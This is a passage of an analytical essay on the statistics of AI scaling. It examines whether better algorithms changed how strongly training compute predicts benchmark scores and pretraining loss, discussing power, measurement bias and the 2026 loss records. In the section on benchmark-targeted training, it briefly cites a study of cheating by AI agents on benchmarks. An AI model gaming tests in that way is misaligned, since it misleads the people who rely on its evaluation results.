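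The estimate also falls well short of significance in a one-sided test, with a p-value of 0.20. One could argue for this test because the hypothesis that better algorithms steepen the slope predicts a rise specifically. The test requires an estimate at least 1.645 standard errors above zero, and it would detect a true 39 percent rise only 36 percent of the time.

Low power would also have made a positive result misleading. The estimated shift had to be at least 0.38, a rise of 59 percent, to be significant in the two-sided test. If the true rise were 39 percent, the significant estimates would average about 77 percent, roughly twice the true value. A significant result would therefore have been good evidence that the slope rose, but not a reliable estimate of the size of the rise.

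### Why interactions need so much data

This problem is common to most studies that look for interactions. The statistician Andrew Gelman gives a rule of thumb in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). A trial might have N patients, half of them men and half women, and give a drug to half of each group. The estimated average effect of the drug is then the difference between two averages, each over N/2 patients. If σ is the standard deviation of outcomes between patients, the standard error of that difference is 2σ/√N.

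The interaction is the difference between the drug's effect in men and its effect in women. Calculating it takes four averages, each over N/4 patients, so its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice that of the average effect. Gelman also assumes that the interaction is half the size of the average effect, as when a drug works somewhat better in one sex. The interaction is then only a quarter as many standard errors from zero as the average effect. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, detecting the interaction with the same power takes 16 times as many patients. A trial with 80 percent power to detect the average effect has only 10 percent power to detect such an interaction.

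The factor of 16 depends on the assumed size of the interaction. In a 2023 post with the same title, Gelman calculates that an interaction as large as the average effect needs 4 times the sample size, and one twice as large needs no extra data. The research-methods blog Data Colada makes a similar calculation for experiments in which a second factor weakens an effect. If the first study needed 100 subjects and the second factor reduces the effect by 70 percent, the second study needs 800.

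The 809-model regression does not fit Gelman's example neatly. Its pooled compute slope, 0.789, is about 4.1 standard errors from zero, which is ample evidence that compute improves scores. If errors were independent and each of three equal periods had a similar spread of compute, the difference between two periods' slopes should have a standard error about √6, or 2.4, times that of the pooled slope, or about 0.47. The reported standard error is 0.193, almost the same as for the pooled slope. Similar errors in a developer's models from one period to the next could explain part of this, but the standard errors may also be too small.

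Even with the reported standard error, plausible shifts in the elasticity are small compared with the uncertainty. Detecting a 39 percent rise with 80 percent power would take about 4.7 times as much data, or roughly 3,800 models. Detecting a 25 percent rise would take about 9,200 models. Detecting a 4 percent rise would take more than 400 times the existing sample, which is more models than anyone is likely to train and document.

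These figures also assume that each additional model adds as much information as each existing one. Another thousand fine-tuned versions of Llama would add little. A few dozen training runs at deliberately varied sizes, by developers not already in the sample, could add more.

### "Not significant" and "no difference"

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled only 100, which gave them a 5 percent chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their confidence interval included differences in the cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

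Altman and Bland cite a survey of 71 trials, none of which found a significant effect. Only 30 percent of the trials were large enough to have a 90 percent chance of detecting even a 50 percent difference between treatments. The 809-model test also falls short of that standard, because it had only about a 38 percent chance of detecting a 50 percent rise in the slope.

Mertens and colleagues claim only that they lack evidence for a shift. Concluding from this that the compute elasticity did not change would repeat the mistake of the researchers in the trial. Altman and Bland (2004), in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, recommend looking at the range of effects that a result allows, and here that range includes both no change and a very large one.

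The 809-model test does not necessarily contradict the LSTM experiment, even though only one of them found a significant difference. *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (Gelman and Stern, 2006) points out that two results can fall on opposite sides of the threshold without differing significantly from each other. *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (Gelman, 2019) gives an example. A p-value of 0.005 usually counts as strong evidence and one of 0.2 as none, yet the underlying estimates are only about 1.5 standard errors apart. If they come from two identical experiments, the difference between them is only about 1.1 times its own standard error.

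The estimated shift of 0.160 is 0.83 standard errors above zero and 0.47 standard errors below 0.250, the shift that would match the 39 percent rise from LSTMs to Transformers. By a simple comparison of likelihoods, the result is about 1.3 times as probable if the slope rose by that much as if it did not change. That ratio is too close to 1 to favour either hypothesis, so someone who began with good reasons to expect a constant slope should still expect one.

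Inconclusive results can become informative when researchers combine them. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks, of which only five showed a statistically significant benefit. Combined, the trials showed a 22 percent reduction in deaths. Repeating the interaction test on MATH Level 5 would be an obvious first step, but it would help less than a new trial does in medicine because the scores would come from largely the same models. A developer whose small models were unusually good could distort both tests in the same way.

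### Testing for equality

To show that two slopes are practically equal, a researcher can use an equivalence test. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and then tests whether the data are strong enough to reject the assumption that the true difference lies outside it. Martin Burton, writing for the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane UK, uses the same logic when he accepts the statement that a treatment "does not work" if there are enough data to show that any remaining effect is trivially small.

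Testing for equivalence means running two one-sided tests, one to reject a difference above the upper margin and one to reject a difference below the lower margin. At the 5 percent level, both tests reject exactly when the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between the two margins.

Suppose we call two slopes equal if the efficiency gain changes by less than a factor of 2 over the 5,000-fold growth in frontier compute. The slopes can then differ by at most log 2 / log 5,000 = 0.301/3.70, or about 8 percent. For a slope of 0.642, that is a margin of ±0.052.

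The 90 percent interval for the last-period shift, −0.16 to +0.48, extends far beyond the margin on both sides, and the estimate itself is outside the margin. The test would pass only with a margin of at least ±0.48, or about 74 percent of the slope. With a margin that wide, slopes would count as "equal" even if they differed enough for the efficiency gain to grow about 560-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5.

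Even a margin that allowed a tenfold change in the gain, about 27 percent of the slope, would barely contain the estimate and would be much too narrow to contain the interval. With the original 8 percent margin, an equivalence test would need more than 100 times as much independent data to succeed 80 percent of the time, even if the true shift were exactly zero. The regression therefore shows neither that the slopes differ nor that they are practically the same.

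### Errors that models from one developer share

All these calculations assume that the reported standard errors are accurate. Mertens and colleagues clustered them by developer to allow for errors shared by models from the same developer. The clustered formula adds up the errors within each developer and calculates the standard error from how much these totals vary between developers. Its accuracy therefore depends mainly on the number of developers rather than the number of models.

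With few clusters, the formula tends to give standard errors that are too small. Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner’s Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, explain that a regression fits its own sample too closely, so its residuals are smaller than the true errors. In simulations they report, a test that should reject a true hypothesis 5 percent of the time did so 7 percent of the time with 30 clusters of equal size, 12 percent with 10 and 21 percent with 5. With 10 clusters of unequal size, the rate was 18 percent.

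Mertens and colleagues do not report how many clusters they used. If the 13 developer categories in their regression were also the clusters, the three groups of smaller developers would contain 687 of the 809 models. In *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?*, MacKinnon (2025) expects "dreadful" results when a single cluster holds more than half of the data. If each small developer were its own cluster, there would be many more clusters, but their sizes would still be very unequal.

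MacKinnon shows how much this can matter with data on 627 economics students in 12 classes. In his simulations, the usual clustered test rejected true hypotheses 10 to 19 percent of the time, rather than the intended 5 percent. A more reliable method, which recalculates the result with each class left out in turn, gave a standard error about 25 percent larger. The table below shows the last-period shift after corrections of this kind, assuming 13 clusters. The critical value comes from the t-distribution with 12 degrees of freedom, which Cameron and Miller recommend as a minimum precaution.

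| Assumption | 95% interval for the shift | Includes a doubling of the slope (+0.642)? |
|---|---|---|
| Reported standard error, critical value 1.96 | −0.22 to +0.54 | No |
| Reported standard error, critical value 2.18 | −0.26 to +0.58 | No |
| Standard error 25% larger, critical value 2.18 | −0.37 to +0.69 | Yes |

The 25 percent comes from a different dataset, so the last row is only an illustration. Larger standard errors would leave the shift even further from significance, so the null result would not change, but they would weaken any claim about which shifts it rules out.

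One better method is the wild cluster bootstrap, which Cameron and Miller describe. The researcher creates many artificial datasets by randomly reversing the signs of all the errors in some clusters, then checks how unusual the real result is compared with the results from those datasets. Mertens and colleagues have published their data and programs, so others could run this check or test both shifts jointly.

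### What the result does support

At face value, the regression rules out a doubling of the compute slope between the first and last periods, because a doubling lies 2.5 standard errors above the estimate. This assumes that log-odds rise in a straight line with log compute and that the model has no important omissions. It is evidence against changes as large as those that Zhang and colleagues found for parameter count, where the coefficient on MATH Level 5 roughly tripled. (Their regression describes the best models of a given size, whereas this one describes the average model.)

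A doubling of the slope was already hard to believe. If the slope had doubled and newer methods were 7.5 times as efficient in the middle of the sample's compute range, the old and new lines would cross at a compute level only 7.5 times below the middle. Newer methods would then do worse than old ones in any model below that level, which is well inside the sample's more than thousandfold range. With a slope 25 percent steeper, the lines would cross about 3,000 times below the middle, where the sample has few models and so little evidence against such a change.

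The null result also supports using a constant slope as a working simplification over this period. If the slope really did rise by 0.160, ignoring the change would cause an error of 0.32 in log-odds for a model with 100 times the typical compute, the difference between a score of 50 percent and one of 58 percent. The unexplained differences between models are much larger. For example, the 41-fold spread in compute efficiency among the major developers' models is equivalent to about 1.3 in log-odds. A common slope is therefore adequate for predicting the scores of most individual models, but it could badly misstate the value of new algorithms at the frontier.

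The simplification becomes riskier over longer periods. The midpoints of the first and last release periods are only about 20 months apart. If the slope were rising by 10 percent a year, it would have risen by about 17 percent in that time, and the test would have had about a 9 percent chance of detecting the increase. After ten years at the same rate, the slope would be 2.6 times as steep as at the start.

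The regression does not directly test whether the elasticity changed in the decade before October 2022. By then, developers had replaced LSTMs with Transformers and DeepMind had published the Chinchilla law. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the progress they can account for to these two developments. The sample also ends in March 2025 and excludes reasoning models, so it cannot show whether compute has the same effect with the training methods developers have adopted since then.

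## Biases that can hide or imitate a shift

Adding similar models to the 809-model test would narrow the interval around the estimated shift but would not correct systematic errors. Some of the systematic errors in this dataset probably lower the estimate, which could hide a real rise in the compute slope, while others raise it and could imitate a rise. Nobody has measured their combined effect.

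### A bend in the line

The interaction test assumes that log-odds rise linearly with log compute within each period. If the true relation is a curve and the periods cover different parts of it, their fitted slopes will differ even if better algorithms don't change its shape.

The major developers' models show signs of a bend. In the regressions by Mertens and colleagues, the slope is 1.096 for the smaller half of these models and 0.467 for the larger half. The gap of 0.629 is about 2.4 standard errors if the two estimates are independent. Even if the standard errors are somewhat too small, the gap is much clearer than either estimated shift between periods.

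A simple curve illustrates the effect on the test:

Y = a + b·x − c·x²

Here x is the logarithm of training compute, and the curve's slope is b − 2c·x. A straight line fitted to models spread evenly around an average of x̄ has a slope of b − 2c·x̄. If models in the last period used more compute on average than those in the first, the later line is flatter and the estimated shift is too low.

The size of this bias depends on how much the average models in the two halves differ in compute, which Mertens and colleagues do not report. If the gap is 1.5 orders of magnitude, roughly what the spread of the full sample implies, the slope falls by 0.42 for each tenfold increase in compute. If the gap is 2.5 orders, the slope falls by 0.25. Doubling the average compute between periods would then lower the later slope by 0.13 or 0.08, respectively, which is large compared with the estimated shift of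 0.160.

The average model may not have grown, however. Compute rose greatly at the frontier, but most models on the leaderboards are small, and developers kept releasing small ones. If the average fell, the same bend would make the later slope look steeper, as if the elasticity had risen. Anyone with the published data could check the averages and add a squared term in log compute to the interaction regression.

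The bend may partly come from the logit transformation, which assumes that a perfect model would score 100 percent. If errors in the answer key limited the corrected score to 90 percent, GPT-4.5, at 84.6 percent, would be 94 percent of the way to the ceiling, and its log-odds would respond to compute only 39 percent as strongly as on an error-free test. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of uncertainty in language-model evaluation, avoids this assumption by fitting an S-shaped curve relating loss to benchmark score and estimating the curve's top and bottom from the data.

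A model that does no better than guessing has a corrected score of zero or less, so its log-odds are undefined. If such models are excluded, the remaining weak models are those that did unusually well for their compute, which flattens the lower end of the line. This would mostly affect the first period, when more models were weak, and so could look like a later rise in elasticity.

Mertens and colleagues also tried other transformations, replacing the odds y/(1 − y) with y^v/(1 − y^v). They used values of 0.7 and 1.2 for v because the data could not determine it. Their main results hardly changed, but they did not repeat the interaction test. The choice of v may matter more for that test because it changes the slope among weak models relative to strong ones. The table below shows the slope on each new scale divided by the slope in ordinary log-odds. This ratio is v(1 − y)/(1 − y^v).

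| Corrected score | v = 0.7 | v = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.79 | 1.15 |
| 30% | 0.86 | 1.10 |
| 50% | 0.91 | 1.06 |
| 80% | 0.97 | 1.02 |

If typical scores rose from 10 percent to 30 percent between periods, choosing 0.7 would raise the later slope by about 9 percent relative to the earlier one, and choosing 1.2 would lower it by about 5 percent. Both effects are larger than the 4 percent difference in exponent between the 2017 and modern Transformers.

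### Errors in the compute estimates

Random errors in compute flatten the fitted line. The models with the highest estimated compute tend to be those whose compute someone has overestimated, so their scores are lower than the estimates would suggest. The opposite happens at the low end. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026), a paper on using a model's predictions as data, gives the standard formula:

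fitted slope = β·σ_X²/(σ_X² + σ_η²)

β is the true slope, σ_X is the standard deviation of true log compute and σ_η is the standard deviation of the errors. If the errors vary as much as compute itself, the fitted slope is half the true one. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) points out that the bias remains even with infinite data. Random errors in the scores do not cause it.

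Equal errors in measured compute would shrink the slopes in every period by the same factor if compute were equally spread out in each. A change in the size of the errors can hide or imitate a shift. In the invented example below, true log compute has a standard deviation of 1, or one order of magnitude, in both periods. A typical error is a factor of either 2 or 4, or a standard deviation of 0.3 or 0.6.

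| Typical error, first and last period | True slopes | Fitted slopes | Apparent shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×, then 2× | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.59, 0.73 | +0.15 |
| 2×, then 4× | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.73, 0.59 | −0.15 |
| 2×, then 4× | 0.80, 1.00 | 0.73, 0.74 | 0.00 |

In the first row, better compute estimates alone produce a shift nearly as large as the one Mertens and colleagues found. In the last row, worse estimates completely hide a 25 percent rise. This bias can be stronger in a real regression, because developer and period effects remove some of the true variation in compute but leave many of the errors.

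The 809-model data are probably closer to the last two rows. Epoch AI could not estimate compute directly for several of the largest models because their developers had disclosed too little. Such models are mostly absent from the first period, when an open model, Llama 2 70B, had the top score. Only 16 models rely on LifeArchitect.ai's estimates, but they include some of the largest, which have the most influence on a slope.

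Mertens and colleagues, for example, put GPT-4.5's training compute at 10^27.6 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, so if training used 40 percent of that capacity, it took 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, or 7 to 32 times less than the dataset's figure. Frontier compute would then have grown roughly 150- to 700-fold since Llama 2 70B, rather than 5,000-fold. The correction would also explain 0.7 to 1.2 of the 1.3 log-odds that the regression attributes to GPT-4.5's poor use of its compute.

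Mixture-of-experts models can cause a similar error. Mertens and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP. DeepSeek reports that the model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula 6·N·D gives 10^25.8 with all the parameters but only 10^24.5 with the 37 billion used per token, 18 times less. If the dataset treats other large mixture-of-experts models the same way, it overstates compute mainly in the later periods and flattens the slopes for those periods.

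Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the LifeArchitect.ai figures are very uncertain. They repeated their main analysis without the 16 models that use those figures and reached the same broad conclusions, but they did not report the interaction test for the smaller sample.

Fine-tuned models are a lesser problem for the compute estimates. Most are listed with their base model's token count, which leaves out the fine-tuning, but including the fine-tuning tokens made little difference where Mertens and colleagues had both counts. The release dates are a bigger problem. A 2023 base model fine-tuned in 2025 counts as a last-period model, though it owes most of its ability to first-period methods. If 30 percent of the last period's models were like this, a true shift of 0.23 would appear as about 0.16.

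Noise in the compute estimates could also account for part of the apparent bend. All the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are in the larger half of the major developers' sample, and their compute figures are mostly guesses. Errors in those figures could flatten the slope in that half even if the true relation were straight.

### Developers with both more compute and better methods

The selection bias that Whitfill describes can distort the estimated slope in either direction. If developers working at larger scale also have better unrecorded algorithms, the estimated slope is too steep and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is too low. If they have worse ones, the slope is too shallow and the rate too high, provided that the negative relation between scale and algorithm quality is not too strong.

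Whitfill gives plausible arguments for both a positive and a negative correlation between dataset size and unrecorded algorithmic quality. Firms with the most data may also have the best engineers. But a firm with much better algorithms has less reason to scale up, because it can lead the market without doing so. Whitfill ran simulations using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, with true progress set at 45 percent a year. The regression estimated 16.5 percent when the correlation between unrecorded quality and log dataset size was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5.

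The strongest sign of bias in real data is a large gap between two estimates of the data exponent. Whitfill cites about 0.37 from experiments that held the algorithm fixed and about 0.04 from the historical regression. If selection caused the whole gap, historical estimates would overstate progress about ninefold. Anson Ho, who led the criticised study, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in a newsletter post for Epoch AI.

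However, selection seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Selection multiplies the exponent by 1 + κ, where κ is how fast unrecorded quality rises with scale. Reducing 0.37 to 0.04 therefore requires a κ of −0.89, which would mean that developers using ten times as much data typically had algorithms nearly eight times less efficient. Whitfill treats the ninefold figure as a first pass and notes that the two estimates could differ for many other reasons.

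κ may have risen between the periods of the interaction test as the best-funded companies stopped publishing their methods, because the largest runs would then increasingly have had the best algorithms too. That would imitate a rise in the slope. But κ may instead have fallen, because developers can test and refine small models more often. Mertens and colleagues found weak evidence, not statistically significant, that developers of larger models use compute less efficiently. They had too few models to estimate how each developer's advantage changed over time.

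### Small models with large teachers

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one, its teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with about 3 percent of the training compute. As Epoch AI notes, compute estimates usually leave out the teacher's training, so they overstate the saving.

The growing use of distillation would have raised the scores of small models relative to large ones and flattened the later slope. For instance, if distillation added 0.3 to the log-odds of last-period models at 10^22 FLOP but nothing at 10^24, it would lower the slope by 0.15. The true shift would then be about twice the estimated 0.160.

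In the 809-model data, for example, the smallest model from a major developer to reach a corrected score of 15 percent is Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which Mertens and colleagues list at 10^21.4 FLOP. Nvidia made it by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining the result on 94 billion tokens, with the original model as its teacher. The listed compute matches the retraining alone. Training the original model on 8 trillion tokens took about 300 times as much compute.

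Mertens and colleagues compare Minitron with an earlier Google model, Flan UL2, which needed 10^23.1 FLOP to reach the same threshold, and report a 50-fold reduction in compute. Including the compute used to train Minitron's teacher turns this reduction into an increase. Nvidia can still make more small models from the same teacher with little extra compute, so a company that already has a teacher does save compute. But the reported reduction is not evidence that better algorithms became less useful at large scale.

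Training aimed at a particular benchmark can bias the test in either direction. Developers may include test questions in the training data, by accident or on purpose, or imitate their style. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of cheating by AI agents, cites evidence of such contamination in popular benchmarks and notes that exact-match filters miss paraphrased questions. The later slope is too flat if small developers train for the benchmark most, to climb a leaderboard, and too steep if large models memorise more of the leaked questions. If every model gained equally in log-odds, only the period effect would change.

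The two leaderboards also test models differently. Hugging Face checks which answer option a model gives the highest probability, whereas TIGER Lab lets the model write out its reasoning first, which usually raises the score. Most of the scores for proprietary and very large models come from TIGER Lab, so this difference probably makes the later slopes too steep.

### Very fast catch-up estimates

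Several of these problems affect an estimate from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier capability falls. For each level on an index of benchmark scores, it finds the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them and fits a line through their compute over time. A weighted average across levels gives a 60-fold fall in compute per year, and the median is 16-fold. By contrast, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates an efficiency gain of only about threefold a year from the falling cost of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

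If the slope is rising, the compute needed should fall faster at high capability levels than at low ones. The catch-up method could in principle detect this, but its results are too erratic to show it. The compute needed falls 30,000-fold a year at one level and only twofold at the next level up.

Each line depends on a few models. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with roughly a fifth of the compute. Compounded monthly for a year, that gain would be 5^12, or about 240 million times. Another objection is that some early models, notably Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability and so made later progress look too fast. Removing both lowers the weighted average from 57 to 44 and leaves the median at 16, so they explain only a small part of the result.

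Because the method keeps the lowest compute figure at each performance level, it also tends to select models whose compute has been underestimated. Distillation and benchmark-targeted training further speed up the measured fall in required compute. The result depends heavily on the choice of models. In the 809-model data, Mertens and colleagues find that the compute needed for a score of 15 percent fell 50-fold among major developers, but about 8,000-fold when they include small developers. In their regression on the full sample, shared algorithmic progress accounts for only a 7.5-fold gain.

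These objections do not rule out rapid catch-up, which affects how quickly a capability spreads. But the model that reaches each performance level with the least compute is a poor guide to the compute slope. A fast fall in that compute may reflect help from a larger model, which a frontier developer could not have had.

### Compute spent on the answer

Newer models can also do better by using more compute to answer. In one of MIRI's comparisons, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the older Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, but it generated about seven times as many tokens on the benchmarks.

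If both kinds of compute raise the score, a more complete model is

Y = a + β·log10(C) + γ·log10(I)

Suppose performance has a slope of β on log10(C), where C is training compute, and a slope of γ on log10(I), where I is inference compute, the computation used to answer. If log10(I) rises by ρ for each unit of log10(C), a regression that omits I estimates the slope on log10(C) as β + γ·ρ. If γ is 0.3 and ρ rises from 0 to 0.5 between periods, because developers increasingly have large models generate longer reasoning, the estimated slope rises by 0.15 although β is constant. If developers do this more with small models, the estimated slope falls.

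The 809-model sample leaves out reasoning models, which avoids much of this problem but also removes a major recent algorithmic improvement from the test. If reasoning training helps large models most, the remaining sample could fail to show a real rise in the slope. When Mertens and colleagues put the reasoning models back in, progress at the frontier appeared to depend somewhat less on training compute.

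Newer models may also make better use of a larger inference budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. It allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt and let the models submit revised answers. It also reused results from 10 models on a set of cybersecurity tasks.

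For each model, they measured the highest success rate and the average gain per tenfold increase in tokens from the point where success exceeded 5 percent until the curve flattened or the budget ran out. The table below gives Kendall's τ between each measure and release date. A value of 1 means every newer model did better than every older one, and 0 means there was no overall trend.

| Benchmark | Peak success | Gain per tenfold increase in tokens |
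|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tasks | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Newer models reached higher peaks on every benchmark except HealthBench, where there was almost no trend. Their gains from extra tokens were clearly steeper only on TerminalBench, FrontierMath and the cybersecurity benchmark. The evidence is much stronger for cybersecurity than for the other two. With six models, chance alone would produce a τ at least as far from zero as those observed on TerminalBench and FrontierMath about one time in seven, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems.

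These slopes measure the response to inference compute, so they are not evidence about training compute. McFadyen and colleagues also measured them in raw success rates. A slope measured this way can steepen when a model moves from the bottom of an S-shaped curve towards the middle, even if the model's log-odds of success rise no faster with compute.

The study shows that the inference budget can bias comparisons between generations. Raising the FrontierMath budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points, and the two oldest models levelled off earlier than most of the newer ones. A small budget would therefore understate the newer models' advantage. If those models also used more training compute, a small budget would make the later compute slope look flatter. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling the usual maximum budget added only 0.3 points,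 so the bias there would be negligible.

Extending the 809-model test beyond March 2025 would make these problems worse. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training. A new test would need separate figures for pretraining, post-training and inference compute, because otherwise a change in how developers divide their compute could be mistaken for a change in how well their algorithms use it.

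## Whether the faster fall in pretraining loss in 2026 means a higher exponent

Pretraining loss avoids several of these problems. Developers measure it before post-training begins, and it does not depend on how much computation a model later uses to answer. They rarely published it until late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each released a record going back several years. OpenAI's loss fell much faster in 2026 than before, and Anthropic's seems to have sped up too. Both records plot loss against time, while the exponent describes how loss responds to compute, so the faster fall is consistent with a rising exponent but does not establish one.

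### The published records

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity, or loss, of its base models, which have been through pretraining only. It measured the loss on code from its own codebase that was held out of training. GPT-3.5 has a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave to the correct next token rose from 37 percent to 40 percent and then 47 percent. Code is more predictable than ordinary web text, so the losses are far lower than those in most published scaling studies.

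Two days later METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fits two joined straight lines to the data on loss against release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR's range is roughly 4 to 10, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

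The trend line before the break averages two very different periods. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about the total that a fall of 0.022 a year would give over the whole period before the break. It then barely changed. The newsletter writer thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 is close to GPT-4 on this measure despite coming almost three years later. The plateau therefore needs explaining as much as the fall that followed it.

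Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 scaling-law study, published Anthropic's record on 4 December in reply to OpenAI, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so one can compare the shapes of the curves but not their values.

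### What sets the speed of the fall

Suppose loss follows a power law in effective compute:

L − E = A·(M·C/C0)^(−α)

M is again the efficiency multiplier on training compute, C, and C0 is a fixed reference amount of compute. Let g_C and g_M be the yearly growth of C and M in natural logarithms, and let α′ be the yearly change in the exponent. If A and E stay fixed, differentiating with respect to time gives

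yearly fall in L = (L − E)·[α·(g_C + g_M) + α′·ln(M·C/C0)]

Loss falls faster if developers add compute or improve their algorithms faster, or if the exponent is rising. The factor in front, L − E, shrinks as models improve. With steady growth and a fixed exponent, the curve should therefore flatten, so an acceleration means something inside the square brackets has increased.

A single jump to a higher exponent would not by itself keep loss falling seven times as fast. Once the exponent settled at its new value, α′ would be zero again, and loss would fall faster only in proportion to α. A rise from 0.10 to 0.12, for example, would speed up the fall by a fifth. To sustain the sevenfold rate, the exponent would have to keep rising from model to model, or the jump would have to coincide with faster growth in effective compute. However, with only a few models since the break, one sudden drop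 in loss can look much like a steeper trend.

In this invented example, the exponent starts at 0.100, the floor is 0.50 and the loss is 0.90 at the break. Loss then falls at METR's later rate for a year. A fixed exponent could produce this curve if effective compute increased enormously. A rising exponent could also produce it with effective compute growing tenfold a year, the pace that *From AGI to ASI* projects. The second explanation assumes that old and new methods perform equally at C0, which is 1/100,000 of the effective compute at the break.

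| Time since the break | Loss | Effective compute needed if the exponent stays at 0.100 | Exponent needed if effective compute grows tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 1× | 0.100 |
| 6 months | 0.822 | 9× | 0.108 |
| 12 months | 0.744 | 140× | 0.119 |

Both accounts fit every point on the curve exactly, so adding more models to the same plot of loss against date could not distinguish between them. A modest change in the exponent has the same effect as a 14-fold gain in efficiency because it applies over the whole range of compute from C0. If old and new methods performed equally at a compute only 1,000 times below the starting point, the exponent would have to reach 0.129.

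Knowing each frontier model's physical compute would narrow the possibilities but would not be enough to tell whether the exponent is higher. If compute had grown tenfold in the example, the remaining factor of 14 could be a constant multiplier or the effect of a higher exponent at that one scale.

### The unknown floor

OpenAI says it does not know the floor E, the inherent entropy of its test data. The floor must be below 0.76, since a model has already reached that loss. It is probably lower than that, because OpenAI expects new capabilities to appear at losses of 0.68 to 0.70. There is little evidence about how far below 0.68 it might be.

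The choice of floor greatly changes what the record implies. The table below holds the exponent at 0.1 and gives the yearly growth in effective compute that would produce each of METR's two rates at losses near 0.90.

| Floor | Year before the break (0.922 to 0.900) | Year after the break (0.900 to 0.744) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3× | 7× |
| 0.30 | 1.4× | 20× |
| 0.50 | 1.7× | 140× |
| 0.60 | 2.0× | 1,500× |

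With a low floor, the growth needed after the break is close to what forecasters already expected for the industry, and the unusual part is how little growth came before it. With a floor of 0.60, ordinary growth could not come near the later rate, and a rising exponent would be a much more attractive explanation. The growth needed also depends on the exponent. At a floor of 0.50, an exponent of 0.15 would reduce it from 140-fold to 27-fold.

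METR's two lines meet at the break, so L − E is the same on both sides of it, and the quantity in square brackets must have grown there by the full factor of 7.1, whatever the floor E is. A wrong guess about E therefore can't explain the acceleration. But the later fall is harder to sustain if the floor is high, since every further step removes a larger share of the loss remaining above it. OpenAI similarly says that progress in perplexity will appear to slow near the floor, even though small gains there will correspond to larger leaps in ability.

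### Delayed scale-ups, research and AI assistance

OpenAI attributes its 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute and less to automation, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. This explanation does not show whether the exponent rose. More compute raises C, but successful research could raise M, α or both, and OpenAI does not separate these effects.

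On the forum LessWrong, the commenter gw (2026) gives a more specific account in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research and then scaled up in a few quick, possibly overlapping steps, using compute that had been available for some time. gw puts five to six months between Spud and the GPT-6.2 generation, enough for a large training run of three to four months. gw calls this account the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

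A rough calculation shows that the fall in loss since GPT-4 doesn't require a change in the exponent. If the floor is 0.50, GPT-4's loss was 0.41 above it and the recent model's is 0.26 above it. With an exponent of 0.1, that reduction takes (0.41/0.26)^10, or about 95, times as much effective compute. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as *The Price of Progress* estimates, three years of progress would provide a factor of 27. Training with 3.5 times GPT-4's compute would provide the rest. On these assumptions, the total fall is about as large as expected, though its timing is unusual.

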